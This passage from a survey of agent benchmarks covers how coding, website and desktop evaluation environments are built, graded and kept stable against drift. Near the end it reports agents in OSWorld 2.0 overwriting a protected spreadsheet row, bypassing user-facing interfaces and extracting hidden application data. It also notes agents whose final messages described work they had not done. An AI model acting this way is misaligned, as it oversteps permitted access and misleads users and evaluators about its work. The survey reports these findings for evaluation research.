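Most of the work goes into the fourth step. A project usually names the packages it needs but often not their exact versions, so installing them today can fetch releases that no longer work with code from 2019. Pan, Wang and colleagues also note in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) that Python has no single way to install a package. Jimenez and colleagues read each project's documentation and built an environment by hand for each release version. A separate environment for each task would have been more reliable but too much work, and a single environment for each repository would have failed on the older code.

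Some tasks were unreliable even after validation. *SWT-Bench* (2024), which reuses SWE-bench's data, leaves out 311 of the 2,294 tasks because the reference solution caused errors or failed some of its own tests.

Other languages add further problems. After an agent edits a C++ program, the harness has to recompile it, or the tests will run the old version. The harness also needs a parser to identify which tests passed from each project's test output. *RepoLaunch* (2026) therefore treats the rebuild command and the parser as a separate problem from getting the project to run initially.

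### From manual work to automated builders

SWE-Gym shows the limits of building environments by hand. Pan and colleagues extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 repositories but built environments for only 11 of those repositories. Building them took about 200 hours, or roughly five minutes for each task they kept.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of available tasks by starting from commits, most of which have no issue attached. Where a commit had no suitable tests, the team generated some automatically. A language model then wrote the problem description from the code change and the failing tests. The team still searched for working build scripts partly by hand.

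In *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang, Lieret and colleagues inserted bugs into the latest versions of repositories instead of using old code. They first had an agent install each repository and checked the result by hand, which took about seven minutes per repository. They made some bugs by asking a language model to introduce an error or to rewrite a function from its description. They made others by running a program that deleted a condition or changed an operator, by combining smaller bugs, or by undoing past pull requests in the current code. A bug became a task only if it broke a test that had passed before. The share that did so ranged from 34% for undone pull requests to 97% for combined bugs. Because all the tasks from a repository share one image, the environments take up 295 GB. Yang and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench's method would need 50 to 150 TB for as many tasks.

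The bugs this method produces are less realistic. The median SWE-smith bug involves only five lines, and a model that breaks a function on request may not make the mistakes that programmers make. To make bugs more realistic, *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) generates new ones from real historical fixes. Four models solved between 17% and 37% of its harder tasks on the first attempt.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) returned to real issues and automated the installation. A language model picks out files such as the README, uses them to write up to three installation recipes, and revises any that produce errors. The pipeline can run continuously, which helps with contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. The team compares each issue's date with the model's release date and marks results that may be contaminated. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3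 resolved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by people, but only 21.3% of SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Memorisation could explain part of that gap, but so could flawed tasks, because nobody had checked the new ones individually.

Repo2Run, which *Change2Task* (2026) describes as a system that writes Dockerfiles using feedback, handles only the build. It produces a runnable repository, but someone still has to supply the issue and the tests. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) criticizes Repo2Run and similar systems for treating installation as a one-time job, and instead saves the commands, checks and repairs for later agents to reuse.

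An agent that can try commands and read the errors is better at setting up repositories than a fixed sequence of model calls. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) compared the two on 103 tasks with known manual set-ups, counting a success only when the automatic set-up found exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as the manual one. With one attempt, the best agent configuration succeeded on 27% of the tasks and the fixed sequence on 12%. With ten attempts, those rates rose to 63% and 16%. For the full dataset, which covers 20 languages, the team allowed one attempt per repository to save money. *SWE-Factory* (2025) uses several cooperating agents to set up repositories.

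| Dataset | Tasks | Reported yield | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 11 repositories, built semi-manually | about 200 hours of labour and 10,000 processor-core hours |
| R2E-Gym | 8,135 | over 2.5 times as many tasks as from issues | partly manual search for build scripts |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | 50% of inserted bugs broke a test | $1,360 and about 20 hours of labour |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | a working recipe in 31% of repositories | up to three recipes per attempted task |
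| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | about 20% of repositories, with one attempt each | $0.087 per repository for model calls |
| SWE-Factory | 269 | 40% of 671 issues | $0.045 per issue |

These yields can't be used to rank the builders, because some are counts of repositories, others are counts of issues or bugs, and the number of attempts differs. The prices also leave out much of the work. Model calls for SWE-rebench V2 cost about $1,900, but validation took 583,809 Docker builds and roughly 26,400 hours of machine time, and the finished images take up 26 TiB.

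A low yield also biases the benchmark toward software that is easy to install, because projects that need private packages, unusual system libraries or several services tend to drop out. An agent's score may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it works on a company's interconnected databases and queues. More build attempts would recover some of the lost projects, but SWE-rebench V2 packages every task in a single container, which excludes many systems with several services regardless of the number of attempts.

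Companies now use the method at large scale. Poolside, which develops coding models, reports in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that it turned about 236,000 commits into 30,000 to 60,000 training tasks. It keeps a task only if the reference solution passes the tests and an empty solution fails them.

### How tests come to fit one fix

SWE-bench validates its tests by running them on only two programs, the old code and the developer's fix. This shows that the tests can distinguish those two, but not whether they give the right result on any other program, such as a different but equally correct fix.

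In the duration example, suppose the developer's code raises the error "unknown unit: x", and the new test checks for those words. The old code fails the test and the reference solution passes it, so the task goes into the benchmark. An agent whose code raises "invalid unit: x" has done everything the issue asked for, yet it scores 0. The developer wrote the test after choosing the message, to keep later changes from breaking their code, and had no reason to allow for solutions that nobody had proposed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that such tests "validate a specific change" and do not define a standard independent of the implementation.

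Names cause the same problem. If the developer adds a function called `validate_unit` and the test calls it directly, an agent that chooses another name fails. Jimenez and colleagues removed candidates whose first test run produced errors typical of missing names, but that filter can't catch tests that require a specific message, output format or default value. In SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues attach a list of the names and signatures that the tests use. This makes the task fairer, though it reveals part of the developer's design. SWE-smith largely avoids the problem because its tests existed before the bug and call functions already in the code.

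A test can also accept incorrect code. One that checks only "5x", for example, would pass a solution that rejects the letter x but no other unknown unit.

### How SWE-bench Pro lengthened the tasks

By 2025, parts of SWE-bench Verified were too easy, since 161 of its 500 tasks needed changes to only one or two lines. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) drew its tasks from pairs of consecutive commits and excluded edits of up to about ten lines. Its reference solutions average 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines in 1.7 files for the original SWE-bench. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a change to many files may just repeat one simple edit.

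Tests for a larger change are more likely to depend on unstated details. Deng and colleagues therefore rewrote the problem statements, added a list of requirements based on the tests, and specified the names of classes and functions where necessary. Professional engineers built the environments by hand. The team ran the reference tests several times to remove unstable ones, and human reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

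The 1,865 tasks come in three sets: 731 public tasks, 858 that the team holds back to check for overfitting, and 276 from private code bought from startups. The first two sets use repositories with licences such as the GPL, which require derived works to stay open. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the code, though it could still end up in a training set.

In September 2025, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code. Exposure to the public repositories during training could also have contributed, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public set of these longer tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

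### Tasks written from scratch

If the issue and its fix have never been public, a model can't have memorised them before the benchmark's release. Two benchmarks from 2026 move towards this to different degrees.

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* bases 34 of its 80 coding tasks on real public commits. It replaces each original issue with a short request in the voice of someone such as a product manager, so a web search for the wording won't lead to the fix, though a model may still have seen the code itself. The other 46 tasks have no upstream code; 24 are fresh reimplementations of existing software and 22 use invented workspaces. The requests deliberately omit file names, interfaces and edge cases. This resembles how colleagues ask for things, but it makes the design of the tests even more important.

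*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) consists of engineering tasks commissioned from specialists with a postgraduate degree, ten years of experience, or both. One task is to make a database engine faster without breaking it. The starting software can be public, but the tasks aren't taken from past pull requests. The grader first checks that the program works on hidden cases and then measures properties such as speed, so it doesn't matter what the agent calls its functions. Where the closest public tools could be run, none scored above 0.259 on a scale where 1 is the estimated ceiling. Three people had to approve each task, and the team accepted 26 of the about 400 that passed the automated checks.

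### Mined or commissioned tasks

Mined tasks are cheap and record problems that real users had, and they can still be hard. *SWE-sweep* (2026) requires agents to find bugs as well as fix them, in 100 public repositories with a total of 4,068 bugs. The median fix is seven lines long, but the model Sol 5.6, at its "xhigh" setting, resolved only 4.7% of the bugs, at about $72 per repository.

The author of a commissioned task can write the request and the grader together, which removes the main cause of tests that fit only one fix. OpenAI, whose audit judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to be broken, now calls for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. The drawback is a small sample. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6% on OWE-Bench in 2026, averaged over eight trials per task at the full time limit, but with 26 tasks the approximate 95% interval runs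 from 46.2% to 63.0%. With 731 pass-or-fail tasks and a score near 50%, the interval would be about 7 points wide instead of 17. More tasks reduce only random error, so a thousand unfair tests would give a precise but wrong score. Commissioned sets can also be unrepresentative. OWE-Bench excludes tasks on which leading agents already did well, and Cole and colleagues warn that its scores don't describe typical engineering work.

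Whether to keep tasks private is a separate choice. WorkBuddy Bench and OWE-Bench are openly released, so future models may train on them, whereas SWE-bench Pro's commercial tasks are mined but private. An organisation choosing a coding agent for its own staff can use the same approach on its internal repositories to get realistic tasks that outside models are unlikely to have seen, in software its engineers already know how to build. It should spend the money it saves on having them rewrite the requests and loosen any test that accepts only the original fix.

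## Building websites for agents and coping with change

Unlike a commit in a code repository, a commercial website can change overnight. Evaluators who test agents on websites have to choose between a self-hosted copy, a recorded snapshot and the live web.

| Environment | What the evaluator controls | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted copy | software, data, accounts, clock and reset | the variety of real sites, and their outages, pop-ups and bot checks |
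| Recorded snapshot | the content of every stored page | any page or action that nobody recorded |
| Live web | the instruction, the starting address and the time of the run | a repeatable starting state, access to the site's database, and the freedom to let agents buy or post things |

Snapshots of websites are better for testing how well an agent reads pages than how well it acts on them. Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of tasks on 137 real websites, stored only portions of each site. As Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?*, an agent tested on stored pages can't explore and can only follow the route an annotator took.

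### How WebArena copies the web

For *WebArena* (2023), Zhou, Xu and colleagues sorted about 200 examples from their own browsing histories into categories and built a site for each of the four most prominent. The shop and the shop owner's management site both run on the e-commerce package Adobe Magento. The forum runs on Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit, and the code-hosting site runs on GitLab. The team also added a map, a calculator, a notepad, user manuals and an offline copy of English Wikipedia from May 2023.

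Most of the data comes from the real websites that these sites imitate. The shop has about 90,000 products, the forum has 127,390 posts, and the GitLab site has 300 repositories, from famous projects to obscure ones. The map covers only the northeastern United States, so the team included forums about cities there to allow tasks that need both the map and the forum. The agent starts logged in as an established user. On the shopping site, this user is a customer with more than 35 orders over two years, which makes questions like "When was the last time I bought shampoo" possible.

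Each site is a Docker image that contains its code and database. To reset a site, the evaluator deletes the container and starts a new one from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Zhou and colleagues note that tasks that only look something up don't need a reset. Skipping the reset is risky, though, because an agent that should only read an order might cancel it by accident, and the next trial would start with the order already canceled.

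The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which are requests with blanks to fill in. An agent that can't handle one template will probably fail several of the tasks made from it, so the 812 tasks give less independent evidence than 812 unrelated tasks would.

WebArena grades answers and actions differently. If a task calls for an answer, the grader requires an exact match with a reference answer, looks for certain words, or uses a language model to judge whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. If a task calls for an action, a small program finds the relevant content through a database query, an API call or a script on the page, and the grader checks that content. For the request to ask on the forum "whether I need a car in NYC", the grader finds the newest post, checks that its URL contains `/f/nyc`, and looks for "a car in NYC" in the text.

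Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, and the correct response is "N/A". When the prompt included a sentence saying that a task might be impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing that sentence raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%. Computer science students completed 78.24% of the tasks. Both GPT-4 scores are from 2023 and are now only of historical interest.

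### What WebArena Verified repaired

WebArena's grader fails some successful trials and passes some unsuccessful ones. In a comparison reproduced by Xue and colleagues, human reviewers judged that Claude 3.7 had succeeded in 55.1% of a sample of WebArena trials, but the official grader passed only 30.8%. Across the agents compared, the reviewers judged that about a fifth of the trials the grader passed were failures.

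In *WebArena Verified*, El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the grading. One original task asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls, and agents interpreted "full address" differently. According to ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, a guide to the new task format, the repaired task asks for the name, state and postcode in separate fields. Agents must also state whether they retrieved information, changed something or only navigated, and whether they succeeded. An agent that reaches the right page but never finds the requested figure therefore no longer passes.

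The new grader checks a log of the requests that the browser sent to the site instead of inspecting the page, so a new page layout won't break it. It also doesn't use a language model, which removes the original judge's errors. On the one baseline agent that El Hattami and colleagues tested, the repairs reduced false negatives (successes marked as failures) by about 11%.

The repaired benchmark has since changed too. The 2025 paper describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks that cuts the cost of an evaluation by 83%, but ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026) lists 258 tasks under the same name. A score on "WebArena Verified Hard" is therefore ambiguous without a release number. In February 2026 ServiceNow also published images up to 92% smaller than the originals, with the Wikipedia and map data as separate downloads. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of the 812 tasks because its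 team could not download the Wikipedia data.

Other teams have made their own repairs. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected tasks and changed the grading before reporting a WebArena score. In February 2026, the highest WebArena score on a tracker run by the company Steel.dev was 74.3%, for the agent WebTactix with DeepSeek V3.2. That score leaves out 13 tasks, and counting them as failures would lower it to 73.2%. The difference is small, but measuring the effect of the other repairs would require running the same agent on both versions.

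### Other copies and borrowed products

VisualWebArena extends WebArena with tasks that require the agent to interpret images. *WebArena-Pro* expands this to 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, some with audio and video. In its 2026 tests, the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of tasks with a limit of 50 steps.

WorkArena instead runs on ServiceNow's hosted business software, a product that companies use, so nobody has to build an imitation. But the evaluator can't restore the whole server from an image, so every trial has to create the records it needs and delete them afterwards. Because an upgrade by the vendor can move a button or add a required field, the evaluator should also store the product's release number with each score.

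REAL instead uses deterministic replicas of 11 widely used websites. Its graders check the final state with a program, use a language model with a written rubric, or combine the two. Replicas make it easy to create rare situations and see exactly what an agent changed. But a replica contains only the features its developers thought to include, so an agent that tries an unusual but valid route may reach a dead end that the real site doesn't have.

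### Testing on the live web

By early 2025, the developers of OpenAI's Operator and of the open-source agent Browser Use had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues doubted these figures and built Online-Mind2Web to check them. They first examined 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference routes. The new benchmark has 300 tasks on 136 sites. Of these tasks, 167 come unchanged from Mind2Web, 24 are rewritten, 34 come from a related benchmark and 75 are new. The team excluded ambiguous tasks and sites with strong bot protection.

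Six agents attempted every task. Each started at a given URL and was told not to use Google Search. At least two people graded each trial from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. Operator succeeded in 61.3% of tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 in 56.3%. The other four scored between 28% and 31%, including Browser Use at 30.0%.

Part of the drop occurred because a simple Google search could solve many WebVoyager tasks. Xue and colleagues built a trivial agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic grader also gave scores that were too high, because it read the agent's final message, which sometimes described work the agent hadn't done. The study changed the tasks and the grading at the same time, so it can't separate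 their effects on the 60-point fall for Browser Use. It shows that the earlier scores were poor predictors of how agents would do on a wider range of sites.

Online-Mind2Web has needed repeated maintenance. According to its change log, the maintainers replaced 36 tasks in November 2025 and ten more by January 2, 2026, about 15% of the benchmark in total. Three of the tasks they replaced in November were ones they had already updated in April. Agents tested in mid-2025 and in January 2026 therefore had at most 254 tasks in common, and the websites had also changed in between. OSU NLP, which runs the benchmark, publishes human grades for each task, so others can at least compare agents on the tasks they share.

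### Searching a fixed collection

For tasks that consist of finding information, a fixed collection of documents is a compromise between using the live web and building websites. BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, has the agent search the live web, so its results depend on the search service and on what is online that day. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection with verified documents. Agents still choose their own queries and what to read, but they all search the same material. Evaluators can also change the search engine while keeping the agent the same, to measure how much each contributes.

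Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, ran the same agents on live and stored versions of two research benchmarks. On the web-search part of BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, the scores were:

| Model | Live web | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |

The gap between the two models shrank from 46.5 points to 19.5. In the live runs, some reference pages had disappeared, some sites returned empty or garbled text to block automated visitors, and advertisements used up the agent's token budget. However, Zhu, Li and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to an unstable web. They built the stored version from the benchmarks' own reference sources and checked it by hand, so the agent had cleaner text and far fewer irrelevant pages to sort through. A fair fixed collection needs many plausible but useless documents.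 Even then, it can't test whether an agent can fill in a form, and its facts become outdated.

### A procedure against drift

Drift also affects desktop benchmarks. XLANG addressed more than 300 issues in OSWorld, its benchmark of desktop tasks, including website changes. The following steps apply to any environment that depends on outside software or data.

1. Pin every version, including the browser and the search engine. Identify images by digest, and record the release of any hosted product.
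2. Freeze dates. Set the site, its database and the browser to the same fixed time, and write "orders from January to May 2023" instead of "orders from the last five months". On a live site, where the clock can't be frozen, choose a date relative to the day of the run, such as a hotel stay two weeks later.
3. Store snapshots of the pages and data used to validate each task. Keep copies of external downloads too, which would have saved the 23 tasks that the *Web$hell* team could not run.
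4. Re-run reference solutions on a schedule, perhaps daily for live sites and after every rebuild for self-hosted ones. A scripted solution can fail because a button has moved while the task is still possible, so a person should look at each failure before retiring the task.
5. Mark volatile tasks, such as those that depend on prices, stock or news, and report the score with and without them.
6. Version the benchmark. Online-Mind2Web adds a date to the identifier of a replaced task. ServiceNow stores a revision number for the task with each result, along with checksums of the grading code and the dataset, so any change to either is visible.
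7. Never compare scores across versions without re-running the agents.

If only the grader has changed and the old logs contain everything the new grader needs, the evaluator can regrade the old trials instead of running new ones. WebArena-Verified supports this because its grader works from stored answers and network logs. A change to the instruction, the data or the website still requires new trials, because the agent might act differently.

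Re-running every old agent may be too expensive, or impossible if a provider has withdrawn the model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, recommend running a few agents on both versions to link the results. Suppose three agents score 60%, 55% and 50% on the old version and 54%, 50% and 45% on the new one. The maintainers can then publish the two versions as a linked series and report the shift. If the third agent instead rises to 56% while the others fall, the versions measure different things and need separate rankings.

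### Realism and control

A copied website leaves out many of the real web's difficulties, such as failed connections, server errors and pop-ups that cover the button the agent needs. An agent may do well in a sandbox partly because it doesn't face these problems there. To test this, Kara et al. simulated common website failures in the network traffic of three benchmarks, WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL, in *WAREX*, and success rates dropped significantly. Copies also cover few sites, and Xue and colleagues argue that full replicas of modern websites are too hard to build in large numbers.

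Zhu, Sun and colleagues reply that a fair comparison requires matched conditions, not identical trajectories. Two agents may click different buttons, see different pages and meet different errors, provided they face the same tasks, access rules, budget and grader. A simulator can generate failures at random from a recorded seed, so every agent faces the same risk of a timeout. On the live web, the evaluator can run both agents on each task at about the same time and repeat each paired run several times, so an outage or redesign is likely to affect both.

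The reply is convincing for comparisons between agents, but a 75% success rate on four copied websites doesn't show that an agent will succeed 75% of the time on real ones. Showing that requires live trials on the kinds of sites where people will use the agent. For most development work, a self-hosted site with deliberate failures is the better choice, since it tests recovery from errors and can still be reset. A smaller set of live tasks, run in pairs and replaced as they expire, can then show whether the gains carry over to real websites.

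## Building desktop and phone environments

Unlike a self-hosted website, which keeps most of its state in one database, a desktop has state spread over files, program settings, open windows, the clipboard and unsaved documents. The harness therefore usually has to reset the entire machine. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this with ordinary software, and several later desktop benchmarks build on it. It has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, in programs such as the office suite LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the browser Chrome. The team lets evaluators leave out the eight tasks that need Google Drive, which may fail to start, so some published scores cover only 361 tasks.

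### From snapshot to score

Each OSWorld task has a configuration file that controls everything from the reset to the grading. For a task about filling gaps in a spreadsheet, a simplified version might look like this:

```
snapshot      clean Ubuntu desktop
instruction   "Fill each empty cell in columns B to E from the cell above."
config        download prices.xlsx to /home/user/
              open prices.xlsx in LibreOffice Calc
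postconfig    bring Calc to the front and press Ctrl+S
result        fetch /home/user/prices.xlsx from the virtual machine
expected      fetch prices_gold.xlsx from the benchmark's file store
func          compare_table(result, expected)
```

Before each trial, the harness restores the snapshot, which is a saved copy of a virtual machine. The setup commands under `config` then add the task's files and open the right program. The agent starts partway through a piece of work, as if a user had handed it a half-finished spreadsheet.

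A small server program inside the virtual machine sends the harness a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text description of the windows and buttons) and carries out the agent's actions. These actions are lines of Python that use pyautogui, a package for controlling the mouse and keyboard. For example, `pyautogui.click(640, 380)` clicks 640 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 380 from the top.

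As in OpenAI's Universe, the machine keeps running while the model computes its next action, so a page can finish loading or a dialog can open between the screenshot and the click. A slow connection to the model can therefore change what the click hits.

When the agent stops, the harness runs the `postconfig` commands, which can include pressing Ctrl+S to save the file before grading. Without that command, a grader that reads the file from disk would fail an agent that filled in every cell correctly but never saved. A task that tests whether the agent saves its work has to leave the command out.

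The grader then collects its evidence. For the spreadsheet task, this is one file, but for other tasks it may be the address of the browser's active tab, a program's settings or the status of a media player. Because each program stores its results differently, Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions, compared with five in WebArena by their count, and any of these functions can contain mistakes.

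### The 2025 repair

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong laboratory that maintains OSWorld, spent more than 400 person-hours on four rounds of checks before its first release in April 2024. AI companies and other users still reported about 300 faults over the next 15 months. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) reports that about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them.

Some tasks had failed because they used live websites. Speedtest.net, for example, removed the option to export results as a CSV file, a plain-text table. The car-rental site Budget added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, and other sites blocked the evaluators' network addresses. The team routed some traffic through proxies and replaced the most heavily protected sites with similar ones.

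Other faults came from timing. One task asks the agent to insert a screenshot at the cursor in a document. To put the cursor on the ninth line, the set-up commands pressed the down key eight times. If LibreOffice was still loading, the key presses had no effect and the agent started with the cursor in the wrong place. The team made the command that opens a file wait until the file is open, and adjusted the pauses between actions for different types of machine.

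Many instructions were ambiguous, and many graders were too strict. One instruction doesn't specify which shade of purple to use for a background. Another task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. The spacing of that line depends on whether the user selects the paragraphs separately or together, and the original grader accepted only one result. The team added tolerances for colours and accepted several correct files for some tasks. It also had to reconsider tasks it had labelled impossible. One was to change the background of the code editor VS Code, which an agent could do by installing an extension that the task's author had not considered.

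XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the graders, and changed instructions only when necessary, to keep scores comparable. The research group Epoch AI says the update also changed most of the instructions. Either way, scores from before and after July 2025 are not comparable.

The laboratory also changed how the virtual machines run. It first distributed disk images for VMware, a commercial virtualisation program. These used much of a personal computer's resources, and a full evaluation took more than ten hours. In the summer of 2024 it added QEMU, an open-source program for running virtual machines, packaged inside Docker containers. One server could then run 8 or even 16 desktops, though the server's speed still limited them. OSWorld-Verified added the option of running up to 50 desktops at once on Amazon's cloud. With 50 desktops, the 361 tasks need about eight rounds, and XLANG Lab says the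 evaluation takes less than an hour.

Standard cloud machines also reduce the variation in scores that XLANG Lab had seen when host computers differed in performance. But the move to the cloud introduced a new delay. LibreOffice took a minute to open for the first time because Amazon loads a new machine's disk gradually, as programs read data from it. The team cut the disk image from 50 to 25 GB and adjusted the disk speed. Developers of desktop environments should time the first launch of each program on the machines that will run the evaluation, because a pause that is long enough on a developer's laptop may be too short on those machines.

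Faults also lasted so long because teams ran the benchmark on their own machines, and those that found a broken task had little reason to report it. Some corrected their own copies, so their scores could no longer be compared with anyone else's. XLANG Lab now offers to run submitted agents itself and marks those results as verified.

### What OSWorld measures after the repair

Epoch AI reviewed the repaired benchmark. One reviewer examined every task, another checked a random sample, and most of the published percentages reflect the rate at which the two agreed:

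| Finding | Share of the 361 tasks |
|---|---|
| Serious errors that make the task invalid | about 10% |
| Dependence on live data from the internet | about 10% |
| Solvable with only a terminal | about 15% |
| Terminal and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking | a further 30% |
| Instructions changed again after July 2025 | about 10% |

These groups can overlap. The errors help the agent in some tasks and hurt it in others. In one task, the agent must zoom out a little from a spreadsheet enlarged to 260%, but the grader checks only that the zoom has decreased, so an unreadable 10% passes. A car-rental task gives two dates, but its grader also requires noon as the time for both. In a third task, the reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27.

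The terminal figures matter most for interpreting a score. A person would fill the gaps in the spreadsheet by clicking and typing, but an agent can do it with a few lines of Python, and OSWorld gives both the same credit. That is reasonable if the aim is to get work done, but a new model that gains ten points may have improved at scripting and not at using graphical programs. Removing the scaffold's code tool doesn't fully prevent scripting. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though its scaffold had no code tool. An evaluator who wants to measure graphical skill should choose tasks that a script can't complete, or count how often agents use scripts.

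Some tasks are also still ambiguous, though Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about which instructions were too vague to be fair. They point out that people completed 72% of the original tasks, which suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28%. The true share could be higher, because a person can pass an ambiguous task by guessing what its author meant.

Most OSWorld tasks are also short: the median task needs six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only about 12% need more than 20. Agents have now passed the human score of 72.36%, which came from college students, some of whom probably had to learn the software as they worked. On August 7, 2026, the top score on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces XLANG's official results, was 90.2%, achieved by Intelligence-Indeed Agent. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single run with a limit of 100 steps and no special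 channel for running code. If about a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, differences between agents at this level may come from how they handle the faulty tasks.

Inspecting only the final state also reveals little about where an agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, which language models judge from the agent's steps. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure and 83.4% on OSWorld. An agent may reach the right result by a route that skips some subgoals, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that OSWorld's graders were too generous.

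### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026 XLANG and its collaborators released a replacement, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), with 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original, and about 70% of the tasks take more than an hour.

One of them is a much harder version of the expense claim described at the start. The agent must submit a travel claim through an old-fashioned reimbursement website. It reads the company's policy in a PDF, finds receipts in a mailbox, matches them with charges on a bank's website and gets the employee's details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should submit. Two records also conflict, and the agent can resolve the conflict only by asking the user.

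To make such tasks repeatable, the team built 31 websites, including a mailbox, a bank, a team chat and a visa application portal. The team controls the sites' starting data and can read their final state. The sites share one invented user's records, so names, dates and amounts agree across them unless a conflict is part of the task. The agent works on a real Ubuntu desktop, as before.

Messages that arrive mid-task test whether the agent keeps checking for new information. In a purchasing task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later message changes the budget and the choice of supplier. When the agent needs information that isn't on the computer, it can ask a simulated user. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) plays this user and may reveal only the facts that the task's author has given it.

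Few tasks have these features. New messages or similar changes matter in ten, a screen that moves by itself in six, and questions to the user in six. Yuan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the credit on the six tasks that require asking the user, and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%. A different result on one of these tasks could remove the gap, so the comparison is weak evidence that either model is better at deciding when to ask.

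The grader checks an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task and ignores the order in which the agent met them. A task counts as complete only if all its checkpoints pass; otherwise the agent gets partial credit. Programs do most of the checking. A language model judges questions such as whether an edited photograph looks as requested. Its judgments account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any one task.

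Yuan and colleagues say the tasks come from real professional scenarios, but professionals wrote few of them. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90%, after learning each field from video tutorials, official manuals and the software itself. Interviews with practitioners produced good ideas but cost too much to use widely. Tasks proposed by a language model often strung together unrelated operations or overlooked other valid solutions. The benchmark tests long computer work more realistically than the original OSWorld, but it may miss habits and standards that only an experienced accountant or engineer would know.

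The new tasks don't guarantee that agents use the graphical interface either. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and direct calls to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these methods and about 37% on the visible interface. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Across 216 trials of these two models, the agents bypassed an interface meant for the user in about 33% of trials and extracted hidden application data in about 14%.

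### Scores by step limit and release

Snorkel AI, a company that helped develop the benchmark, hosts its public leaderboard. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* gives results for three step limits. In this selection from the launch results, the first number is the percentage of tasks completed and the second is partial credit:

| Model and settings | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max effort, batched actions | – | – | 20.6 / 54.8 |
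| Claude Opus 4.7, max effort, single actions | 4.6 / 20.3 | 13.0 / 39.8 | 13.9 / 49.1 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh effort, batched actions | 13.0 / 46.7 | 13.0 / 49.5 | 13.0 / 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, max effort, single actions | 4.6 / 20.0 | 6.5 / 35.8 | 8.3 / 41.5 |

With a limit of 150 steps per task, GPT-5.5 completed almost three times as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.7, but with a limit of 500, Claude Opus 4.7 completed one more task than GPT-5.5. The lower limit cut off much more of Claude Opus 4.7's work because, in this configuration, it could perform only one action per step, while GPT-5.5 could perform several. Under the 500-step limit, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task and GPT-5.5 averaged 95. A limit on individual actions, time or cost would have produced a different comparison.

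The best configuration at launch cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for one run of the benchmark. Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of the models analyzed finished a task longer than 163 minutes.

However, 44.4% of the tasks that people can finish within half an hour were hard for the agents, meaning that the agents earned less than 30% of the credit on average. In a hotel-booking task, for example, an advertisement drifts across the screen. People close it easily, but the agent finds the close button in a screenshot, and the advertisement has moved by the time the agent clicks.

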